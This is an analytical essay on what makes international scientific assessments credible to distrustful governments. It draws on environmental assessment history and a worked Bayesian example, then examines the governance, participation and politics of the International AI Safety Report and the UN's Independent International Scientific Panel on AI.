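# What makes an international scientific assessment of AI risk credible to rival states

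## Why some scientific assessments change policy and others are ignored

A scientific assessment is an organised, public effort to gather and judge existing knowledge so that it can inform decisions. Governments and international bodies have sponsored assessments of climate change, the ozone layer, acid rain, biodiversity and many other subjects. The best known are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Each country could rely on its own scientists, but most see an advantage in pooling expertise and data when a problem crosses borders. A few assessments have helped move a subject from scientific meetings into treaty negotiations, while others took years and had almost no effect on the governments they addressed.

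Artificial intelligence now has two international scientific assessments, the International AI Safety Report and the reports of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, has declined to back the first and voted against the body behind the second. Both are too new to show what would make governments that distrust one another believe such a report and use it, so most of the evidence has to come from older assessments. The largest body of research covers environmental assessments.

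### Three judgements that users make

Researchers in the Global Environmental Assessment project, based at Harvard University, set out in the 1990s to explain why some assessments influence policy and others do not. By 2001 they had examined more than 12 assessment processes and written more than 30 papers, according to *Designing effective assessments* (Eckley, 2001), a report for the European Environment Agency. They counted an effort as an assessment only if it was formal enough for an outsider to identify the participants, the products and the authority that issued them, according to *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006). It also had to be public, which excluded advice that a scientist gives a minister in private.

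The researchers found early on that a report's influence almost always depended less on the report itself than on the process around it, meaning who took part, which questions they asked, and how scientists and officials dealt with one another before and after publication. They had expected influence to depend on what the reports contained and how closely their authors worked with the officials who would use them. Credibility mattered too, as they had expected, but sound science was only one of three things that an influential assessment seemed to need.

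The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 is the project's standard example of good science that had little effect on policy. The United Nations Environment Programme organised it, and more than 1,500 scientists contributed to a report of over 1,000 pages. To keep politics out of the science, its organisers kept it independent of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty whose delegates were meant to use it. Reviewers were generally pleased. *From Science to Policy* (Cash and Clark, 2001) reports that the treaty's members largely ignored the assessment and that some developing countries were hostile to it. One participating scientist said it “sank like a lead balloon”. Some governments in the negotiations had refused to condone any outside scientific assessment, and one critic complained that the scientific community had simply decided an assessment was needed and gone ahead.

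The biodiversity report had credibility, which the project defines as a user's belief that an assessment's facts and reasoning are sound. Users lose that belief when they find, for example, a faulty measurement or a model that omits a crucial process. The report lacked salience, a user's belief that an assessment bears on decisions the user has to make. Eckley imagines a regulator who commissions a study of acidification to help set rules for power stations but receives a study of how pollutants travel through the air. The regulator has no use for it, even if every line is correct. The report also lacked legitimacy, a user's belief that the people behind an assessment worked fairly and considered the user's concerns. Less powerful countries often do not see “global” assessments as legitimate when they had little say in them.

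Clark, Mitchell and colleagues (2002), in *Information as Influence*, describe all three as qualities that audiences attribute to a report, rather than fixed properties of it. Cash and Clark point out that identical findings would have different effects on policy if they came from the IPCC, the US Department of Energy or Greenpeace. Any claim that an assessment is credible must therefore specify the audience, and a design that satisfies one government may do nothing for another. The 2006 account adds that a given user seems to need to see some minimum of all three in an assessment, and that even this does not guarantee influence.

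Measures that raise an assessment's credibility, salience or legitimacy can lower one of the others. Including groups that the organisers had previously left out tends to raise legitimacy, and it may raise salience too, because the newcomers ask questions that matter to them. But a broader group of authors can also make the result look less expert. By contrast, the organisers of the biodiversity report protected its scientific independence by keeping their distance from its intended readers, who found much of it irrelevant.

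### Villach, India, Poland and Bulgaria

In October 1985, 89 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, to assess the effect of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases on the climate. Many histories treat the meeting as the point at which climate change became a political issue. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the Villach findings with those of earlier assessments and found that the science had hardly changed, although histories often credit a new scientific consensus for the political shift. Villach put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same range that the US National Academy of Sciences had given in 1979. If anything, the background study for the meeting widened the range and projected a slower rise in carbon dioxide than an assessment published four years earlier.

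By 1985 the advice had changed a great deal. A 1980 conference in Villach, with the same three sponsors, had judged that a plan for managing carbon dioxide would be premature. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council had urged “caution not panic”. The 1985 meeting told governments that their energy and fossil fuel policies could profoundly affect the rate of warming, and asked its sponsors to consider a global convention if one proved necessary.

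Franz offers several reasons for the new boldness. The participants came in a personal capacity, and the organisers asked them to set aside their national policy perspectives. Engineers and government scientists from outside climatology attended alongside the specialists, and much of this was new to them. The meeting also gave much attention to gases other than carbon dioxide, such as methane and chlorofluorocarbons. Counting these gases moved the expected date for the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide forward to perhaps 2030, within the participants' lifetimes. Earlier reports had noted the importance of these gases, but few people had acted on it. And in March 1985 governments had adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer, so a treaty about the atmosphere no longer seemed far-fetched.

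The organisers did little to publicise the conclusions, which spread mainly through the participants. One of them, Gordon Goodman, advised the United Nations commission on environment and development under Gro Harlem Brundtland. Several observers credit him with drafting the climate passages of its widely read 1987 report, which rest almost entirely on the Villach conclusions. Villach scientists also supplied the background paper for a 1988 conference in Toronto. The conference called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but this target had little basis in the scientists' work, which had suggested cuts of up to 66%.

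The freedom that allowed the Villach group to reach bold conclusions also lost it support. Officials from the US Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the report, and that the group was too unrepresentative to dictate the terms of international action. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department, however, supported the idea of a convention. Agencies within one government may therefore disagree about whether an assessment is legitimate. The US government compromised by backing an intergovernmental panel of scientists nominated by governments, which became the IPCC.

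Villach is strong evidence that two assessments with nearly the same science can have very different effects, but weaker evidence about why. The ozone agreement encouraged the scientists to make bolder recommendations, and it may also have made governments more willing to listen to them. A heat wave in the United States in June 1988 then drew many reporters to the Toronto conference. Franz therefore acknowledges that the assessments may have been more a step in the process than its starting point.

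In India, by contrast, reports that were influential in industrialised countries had only a limited effect. Frank Biermann's study, *Big Science, Small Impacts – in the South?*, attributes this partly to the low priority of global environmental issues in national politics, a shortage of independent Indian research capacity on these subjects, and the participation of too few experts from developing countries in the assessments. The first is a problem of salience, and the last is mostly one of legitimacy. The shortage of research capacity is harder to classify. A government without its own specialists has trouble judging whether even a good foreign report is sound.

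Kandlikar and Sagar (1997), in *Climate Change Science and Policy*, report that climate change received little attention in India, which was restructuring its economy under an agreement with international lenders. Parliament reportedly discussed it once. Proposed trade rules on intellectual property were debated by everyone from the Delhi elite to poor farmers, because the economic stakes were obvious. The researchers also describe a suspicion that industrialised countries, which had cut few of their own emissions and were reluctant to discuss sharing technology, had “a hidden economic agenda lurking under a global ‘green’ cover”. An international research community made up mostly of experts from those countries was in a poor position to dispel that suspicion, however objective its members thought they were.

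The best evidence that design itself matters comes from Poland and Bulgaria, when they were aligning their air-quality laws with the European Union's. Liliana Andonova compared how people in the two countries responded to economic assessments that the European Union and the World Bank had commissioned. *Doing is Believing* argues that parties with divergent interests accept expert knowledge when they are consulted broadly while experts are producing it, and that consulting them on a finished text is too late. The later version of the work explains the two countries' different responses by the assessment process at every stage, from data collection to the final report. Andonova also found this sort of participation hard to arrange, because it takes institutions strong enough to involve the relevant audiences and still keep expertise separate from politics.

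### How much weight the finding can bear

Clark and colleagues write that they aimed to articulate and explore propositions, and they leave hypothesis testing to others. The idea of the three attributes emerged from a first round of cases, and the same researchers then went back to their cases to look for those attributes more systematically. The cases that suggested the idea are therefore not an independent check on it.

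In the 2006 volume, Stacy VanDeveer attributes the growing influence of acid-rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe largely to changes in the political context rather than to their design, since the assessments themselves had changed little. The earlier *European Politics with a Scientific Face* (VanDeveer 1998) suggests how this could happen. Officials in the smaller and formerly communist states read the assessments as a sign of where the big European players intended to take policy, and concluded that they should pay attention. If this is right, a report can change what a government does without persuading anyone there about the science.

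The theory also risks being circular. The project never settled on a definition of an effective assessment, and Eckley explains that its members found it easier to start with failures and sort the reasons for them, which fell into the three categories. A sceptic could object that almost any ignored report will look irrelevant or unfair to somebody in hindsight. To rule that out, researchers would have to record what users think of an assessment before anyone knows whether it will be ignored. Members argued that no single definition could cover everything an assessment might do, from introducing a new policy option to drawing new people into a debate. That is a reasonable defence of a broad approach, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Scholars were still arguing in the 2020s about how to tell whether a global assessment has had any influence.

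Another complaint is that the three-part test is obvious. Cash and Clark partly agree, calling the attributes little more than formalised common sense. They reply that ineffective assessments outnumber effective ones by a disturbing margin, so common sense has evidently not been enough.

Later work has not always treated the three as equally important. Haas (2017), in *The Epistemic Authority of Solution-Oriented Global Environmental Assessments*, argues that the influence of assessments that propose solutions depends on their legitimacy. That emphasis seems right for reports that tell governments what to do, since such advice creates winners and losers. But the Indian case suggests that legitimacy is not enough, because even a perfectly fair process would have left climate change near the bottom of the country's agenda in the early 1990s.

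The findings that hold up give a useful list of ways an assessment can fail, supported by a fair amount of case evidence. They do not provide a method for making one succeed, and they provide little evidence of how much any one design choice matters.

### Why a rival state discounts what it reads

Realists in international relations, who see states as competitors for power, raise a more basic objection. As Clark and colleagues summarise their view, national policymakers believe that other governments produce and spread information to manipulate them. A global assessment is then another way for strong countries to steer weak ones, and it will have the least effect where security or major economic interests are at stake. Rival states think this way, since a rival state is one that expects others to use information to gain an advantage over it. If realists are right, better procedures will not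 help much, because states distrust the source.

The reply begins with governments' need for expert advice. Governments often do not know what is in their own interest, particularly when their welfare depends on what other countries do and the subject is complicated. An oil spill or the discovery of the ozone hole makes them realize this. Officials then look for experts, and prefer those with ties to scientists abroad, because such experts better understand the problem and the possible remedies.

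These two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a government can badly need information and still distrust whoever supplies it. The natural solution is to use its own scientists as go-betweens. American officials did much the same after Villach when they asked for a panel of government nominees. The practical question is therefore how much a distrustful reader will discount a report, which a small calculation can help answer.

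Suppose a rival state's advisers think there is a 20% chance that a new kind of AI model poses a particular danger. An international report then concludes that the danger is real. The advisers think the report's authors would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the danger existed. They put the false-alarm rate, which is how often the authors would raise the alarm if the danger did not exist, at 10%. A false alarm could come from error or because somebody stood to gain.

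Suppose the danger is real in 20 of 100 such situations, and the authors announce it in 18 of those 20 and in 8 of the 80 harmless ones. Then 18 of their 26 announcements are true, so an announcement should raise the advisers' belief in the danger from 20% to 69%. If the advisers put the false-alarm rate at 60% instead of 10%, they should expect announcements in 48 of the harmless cases. Only 18 of 66 announcements would then be true, and the same report would raise their belief to only 27%.

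| False-alarm rate, as the rival sees it | Belief after the report announces the danger | Belief after the report finds no danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic (Bayes' rule) works the same way with any others. If the false-alarm rate were 90%, equal to the detection rate, the announcement would carry no information, because the authors would be just as likely to make it whether or not the danger was real. More expertise does little to fix this. Even if the authors detected every real danger, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100%, a rival who still put the false-alarm rate at 60% would raise its estimate of the probability of danger only to 29%.

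Caution can even make a warning more persuasive. If a demanding procedure led a scientific body to announce only half of the real dangers, but convinced the rival that false alarms were down to 10%, an announcement would raise the rival's belief to 56%, twice the level achieved by the more sensitive but distrusted report. The drawback is that a finding of no danger would be less informative, lowering the rival's belief only to 12%.

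Taking part in an assessment is one way a rival state could come to believe that its false-alarm rate is lower. A scientist whom the government already trusts, and who attended the drafting, knows which evidence the authors rejected and can report any pressure on them. If that scientist reports no problems, officials have evidence that they could not get from foreign assurances. Andonova's cases also suggest this, as does the aftermath of Villach, when governments distrusted a small advisory group on greenhouse gases and wanted a forum that included their own scientists. Token participation is unlikely to have this effect. Kandlikar and Sagar observed that researchers in developing countries mostly met one another through networks that ran via the industrialised world, which still shaped the research questions.

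Data that a rival state can check reduce the need for trust. If its own laboratories can repeat a measurement, they can expose a false alarm, and authors who expect that scrutiny have reason to be careful. But checking requires people and equipment, and an open dataset does little for a government that is short of them. Biermann's account of India shows the effects of such a shortage.

Findings can also persuade because they go against their authors' interests, which removes the usual motive for a false alarm. Thomas Malone, an American scientist, had stressed the uncertainties of climate science and urged caution in testimony to Congress in 1984. The next year he told the Villach meeting that it was time to start work on a convention, “as a reversal of a position I held a year or so ago”, even though he had a public record to protect. The table shows a related effect for a reader who suspects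 an assessment's authors of alarmism and assumes a false-alarm rate of 60%. A warning barely changes this reader's estimate of the probability of danger, but a reassurance lowers it from 20% to 6%.

It is less clear with AI what would count as a finding against interest. If scientists from a leading AI country reported that their own companies' models were dangerous, they would seem to be speaking against their own interest. But a rival trying to catch up might still suspect a plan to slow everyone else down, much as Indian observers saw an economic motive behind industrialised countries' concern about the climate.

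## The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and the 29 countries represented there, including the United States and China, agreed to support a scientific report on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) commits the report to summarising existing research without recommending policies. Britain chose the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio as chair and supplied the secretariat.

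Governments nominate experts to comment on drafts, but Bengio decides the final text, and governments do not approve it. The report is therefore much quicker to produce than one that delegates negotiate line by line, but any government can say that the conclusions are not its own.

### Three editions in two years

The team wrote an interim report in about six months, in time for the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that the team had excluded company representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. But companies also do much of the research on AI risk, so he invited them to send evidence for the next edition.

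The first full report followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. It covered a wide range of risks, from fraud and cyberattacks to bias, copyright and energy use. The report included evidence only up to 5 December 2024. Between that date and publication, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which beat many human experts on some tests of programming and science. In a note at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) acknowledged that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

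The team issued two shorter updates later in 2025, evidently because a yearly report was too slow. The first, on capabilities, came out on 15 October, and the second, on safeguards, came out on 25 November (Australian government, *First key update*, 2025; *Second key update*, 2025).

The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before a summit in New Delhi. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to other assessments. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In September the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the main risk factors for such a loss of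 control had come together in a real incident.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second full report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | More than 100 |
| Company reviewers | None | 14 | 18 |
| US nominee on the panel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese nominee on the panel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section for differing views | Yes, with two notes | No | No |

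The narrower scope may make the report less salient. The 2025 edition had a section on the concentration of AI research in a few Western countries and China, but the 2026 edition does not. Yet in a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that, for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and he called for fair access to computing power and data. A government with those priorities will find less in the new edition that is relevant to its decisions.

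The February 2026 edition was still the latest in December 2026. The report has no permanent host. Britain agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they choose a long-term international host, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A year later, the secretariat was still at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal where Bengio works.

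### Who controls the text

The British government published the report's rules in February 2024 and said they were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, but they give the chair far more power than the IPCC's procedures give any one scientist. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has final authority over the report's scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording.

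For the 2026 edition, a writing team of more than 30 people drafted the chapters, and outside specialists read the early versions. The team then sent a combined draft for review to the Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees, a group of senior academic advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The writers and the chair considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

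The panel has a few rights that the other reviewers lack. The rules call for it to meet at least twice for each report. The secretariat collects its comments and coordinates the resulting edits, and the chair and secretariat try to bring members to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides, so no member can block a sentence. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can ask for a dissent note, which states their disagreement in a published footnote or appendix.

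These rules covered only the interim report and the first full report, and were to be reviewed before any later one. But in July 2025, with the second edition under way, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page still referred to them and described the option of recording dissent.

The January 2025 edition listed the panel's members without defining what they had contributed. In October, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) added that the panel had “provided technical feedback only”, and that neither the panel nor the report endorsed any particular policy. The November update and the 2026 edition have the same wording.

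Publicity for the report tends to blur what government backing involves. A press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes the report as “backed by” a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A government only has to name an expert to “back” the report in this sense. The total also includes the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Only 29 countries nominated a member, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

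The British government claims that neither industry nor government influenced the content of the 2025 edition. No government or company had a veto, and Bengio writes that Britain agreed to give the scientists complete independence. But the secretariat, which sits partly inside a British government institute, advises the chair on which writers to recruit and how to make the text suitable for officials. Several panel members also work for their governments, and their comments are meant to influence the text. This does not show that Britain steered the findings, but the rules do not require anyone to publish the panel's comments or the chair's reasons for rejecting them, so a government that distrusts Britain has little evidence beyond the word of those involved.

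Bengio's authority raises a similar difficulty. He has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and readers who consider him an alarmist will expect more false alarms from a report he controls. The choice of advisers partly answers this concern. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given similar warnings, was a senior adviser to both full editions, and so was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of such forecasts. But the rules offer dissent notes only to panel members, so an outsider cannot tell from a list of names whether a sceptical adviser was satisfied with the report or overruled by the chair.

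The panel members are probably the best way to reduce distrust. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list, they are to share and promote the findings in their own countries. In that role, they could tell their governments how the chair handled objections. How well this works depends on whom each government picks. In July 2025, China's nominee was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan's was an executive at Sony, and the American one was a government lawyer. Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone.

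### Evidence and uncertainty

The International AI Safety Report relies on existing research, which any government can look up for itself. Because AI advances faster than academic journals publish, the report does not require its sources to be peer reviewed. The 2025 edition instead lists six signs of a high-quality source: it makes an original contribution, engages fully with earlier work, discusses objections in good faith, describes its methods clearly, admits its limitations and has influenced other scientists. The last sign is odd because flawed papers can also be influential, and it puts very recent work at a disadvantage.

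Some of the report's most important evidence comes from the companies under assessment. The reference lists mark many company sources with an asterisk, which alerts suspicious readers but does not help them check the results. For example, the 2025 edition reports that one company raised its estimate of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Another government's laboratory could test the model once it was on sale, but could not see all the evidence behind the company's estimate. The report acknowledges that companies often share little about their systems, especially before release.

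The International AI Safety Report is open about disagreement. On loss of control, the 2025 edition reports a broad consensus that AI systems at the time were not capable enough to pose the risk, but describes experts as divided over the next several years. Some consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. The report does not specify how many experts hold each view or what probability counts as "modest". Calibrated language, which gives each likelihood term a fixed, stated meaning, would have been more informative.

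This approach makes agreement easier but the report somewhat less useful. The 2025 edition's finding that progress in the coming months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid is hard to dispute, but it is too broad to help a regulator much. To be more specific, the 2026 edition includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to accelerating progress. It also separates risks with robust evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from those for which the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A distrustful reader could therefore accept the findings on the first group without accepting those on the second.

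### The Irish objections

Both notes on the interim report's "Differing views" page come from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who worked at the country's science funding agency. In the first, he objected that the report's general tone was too negative. The report did say that the future of AI was not predetermined, but he feared that its language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

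In his second note, he asked that future editions assess the effects of generative AI on the information people receive, on education and on democratic processes, and include the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

The January 2025 edition seems to respond to the first objection. One of its key findings begins “AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future”, and the report warns that uncertainty can lead to fatalism. The second objection had less effect in the long run. The 2026 edition covers manipulation and human autonomy but leaves broader questions of human rights and fairness to other assessments.

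Neither full edition has a section for differing views, although the rules also allow dissent in footnotes. But the contributors to the 2025 edition write that they still disagreed on several questions, “minor and major”. Some nominees may have won their argument during drafting, and others may have thought a public objection not worth the trouble. A dissent note is also of little use to a government that objects to taking part at all.

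### The United States leaves and China stays

Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the interim report and the first full report. In July 2025, more than five months into the Trump administration, the UK government's list of members still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department. The 2026 edition does not name the United States among the countries with nominees. When that edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. He said the country had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The rules do not mention a signature, so he presumably meant that the administration did not want the country's name on the report.

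The Commerce Department did not answer a reporter's request for comment, and the closest official statements concern AI governance in general. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists rejecting global governance as a theme of the American delegation's remarks. Michael Kratsios, the presidential science adviser who led the delegation, told the summit, “We totally reject global governance of AI”, SpaceDaily reported. He was not speaking about the report, which makes no policy recommendations and has no governing authority.

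Everything beyond that is guesswork. Press coverage suggested that the administration either disliked the content or was simply pulling out of international commitments, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. A general withdrawal fits better with what Kratsios said, and no official has publicly identified a finding that the administration rejects. But the United States did see drafts, so an objection to the content cannot be ruled out. Better procedures or more careful wording in an assessment might win back a government that objected to the content, but would do little to win back one that objects to international bodies as such.

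American experts stayed involved after the US government left. Researchers at American universities helped to write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it, as they had the previous one. OpenAI, which did not review the 2025 edition, also reviewed this one. But the report lost an official channel into Washington, and with it a nominee who could vouch for the process there.

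China has taken part in every edition. Its nominee for the first two was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who was still on the official list in July 2025. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers to all three editions, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, helped write them. Chinese companies have taken part less. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, reviewed the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition lists models from several Chinese companies but no Chinese company among its reviewers, and the reason is not public.

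No government endorses the findings, so this does not amount to a Chinese endorsement. Press coverage is not an official position either. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, an article for the state-run newspaper *China Daily*, Xu (2026) described a Washington seminar on the 2026 edition and wrote that both the report and the speakers had highlighted an urgent need for stronger international coordination. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so that emphasis probably came partly from the speakers and the newspaper.

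### Signs of use

The report has been most visible at the summits. Organisers presented the interim report in Seoul and the first full edition in Paris, and planned to showcase the second in New Delhi. Ministers from South Korea, France and India wrote forewords to the editions for their own summits, and British ministers wrote forewords to all three. The British government also published the 2025 executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. This shows that governments were willing to promote the report, but its presentation at summits is poor evidence that any of them changed a decision because of it.

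Australia offers a more specific but still modest example. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page summarises the second edition and names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national research agency CSIRO. It cites the uncertainty about progress up to 2030 as a further reason for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt suitable risk management practices. The government has thus drawn a policy lesson from a finding and presented it to its own public, alongside the name of a national expert. But Australia is a close ally of Britain and had little reason to distrust the report.

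Stronger evidence would be a law or summit declaration that relies on a particular finding, or an official's statement that the report changed a government's position. Even shared wording would be hard to interpret because, as with Villach, the people behind the report also advise governments in other roles. Bengio was already on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board when Britain appointed him.

The report also competes for official attention. In July 2026 the United Nations convened its 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's own panel produced the scientific report that informed the meeting, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

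## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The panel's mandate comes from the governments it is supposed to inform. This gives it a stronger claim to legitimacy, especially among developing countries, than the International AI Safety Report, which Britain set up and invited other countries to take part in. But the governments left most of the panel's procedures undecided, and less than six months later the United States voted against appointing its members.

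### What governments agreed to

Under resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they write a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, where the experts present this report. They can also publish thematic briefs when they think a subject needs one. Their reports must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it.

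The secretary-general proposes members after an open call, giving “due consideration” to governments' nominees. The Assembly then appoints the members, no more than two of whom may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date, but nobody has to publish them. The resolution provides no new UN money for the secretariat. It encourages voluntary donations and requires the UN to make them public.

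Military AI is outside the panel's mandate. In a June 2025 draft, UN General Assembly negotiators applied the word "non-military" only to the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for a panel. The final text also limits the panel's own activities to the non-military domain. The limit probably made agreement easier, because few governments would welcome an outside assessment of their weapons, but it keeps the panel from assessing the uses of AI that rival states have most reason to fear. It is also hard to apply. Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, told the Assembly in June 2026 that members had left out military applications but considered AI-assisted cyberattacks, which criminals and terrorists could also carry out. His remarks are in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

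The panel's independence was one of the contentious subjects in the negotiations. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). His bloc wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. After the Villach climate meeting, however, American officials objected that a report came from independent scientists rather than governments. Whether a country wants some control over the experts may therefore depend less on its wealth than on whether it expects others to dominate them.

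The richer countries largely got what they wanted, but governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel. Oweke says they settled for a vague resolution, adopted “out of political expediency”. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write its rules of procedure and then administer them, whereas member states decide the rules in the UN-linked bodies on climate change and biodiversity.

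Governments also wanted to limit the role of UN agencies, which compete with one another for digital mandates and donors' money. They were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the panel's secretariat. That office coordinates it anyway, with staff from two other UN agencies, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The *FAQ* also states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

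### The vote on the members

The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, though the United States could have asked for one. At the same meeting, it asked for a vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

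On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the 40 proposed members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour.

The American representative objected strongly, “with sovereignty in mind”, and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a “significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence”, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, “rather than attempt to regulate or stifle the development of” technologies that “will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century”.

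She objected before the panel had met, so she was not objecting to any finding. The panel cannot regulate anything, but its reports go to the Global Dialogue, whose co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on “common understandings” about priorities for governing AI. A government that sees AI as a contest between states could reasonably expect those talks to produce pressure on the leading state.

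Ukraine supported the panel but had “serious reservations” about the Russian member because of his links to Russian institutions and his management role at a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject him alone. Britain voted in favour and asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

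### Passports and employers

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, come from 37 countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page gives their backgrounds. These are the members from the United States, China and Russia, and those who work for large technology companies:

| Member | Country | Position |
|---|---|---|
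| Vipin Kumar | United States | Professor, University of Minnesota |
| Martha Palmer | United States | University of Colorado Boulder |
| Haitao Song | China | AI expert working across research, policy and industry |
| Jian Wang | China | Director of Zhejiang Lab, founder of Alibaba Cloud |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Managing director at Sberbank, chair of the national AI ethics commission |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Head of a Microsoft research lab in Kenya |
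| Joëlle Barral | France | Research leader at Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce, professor at Stanford |

The cap on nationalities does not stop one country's companies from employing several panel members. Four members work for American technology companies, and none counts as American under the cap. Hoda Heidari, the member from Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Senegal's Adji Bousso Dieng is at Princeton. A suspicious government will probably look at members' employers as well as their nationalities. It may also doubt that a compatriot who has made a career abroad can vouch for the process. Indian researchers had a similar complaint about climate science in the 1990s.

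The other 156 member states have no national on the panel. Two Americans sit on it, but they have no official role in briefing the US government, which voted against their appointment. By contrast, the nominees on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel are supposed to share the report's findings at home.

### Forty authors and four months

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel had to deliver a report by the Global Dialogue's first session in early July. The report could not be comprehensive, so they called it preliminary. Ressa said at the United Nations launch that they had written it in about a month and a half.

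The members divided the work among seven groups, which covered:

- advances in AI science
- uses in fields such as health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management and governance

Panel members ranked the working groups they wanted to join and could read any other group's drafts or attend its meetings. A volunteer kept each group on schedule but had no extra say over the content. The whole panel met every week. After a meeting in Madrid in April, the members added an editorial group to make urgent decisions about the text. It included at least one volunteer from each working group, and any member could attend its meetings.

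In Madrid, panel members also discussed what to do if one member disagreed so strongly with a conclusion that it held up the report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and choose whether to sign off on it. The report would state any member's disagreement at the end, but no member could veto the majority's view. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody had used the option to dissent.

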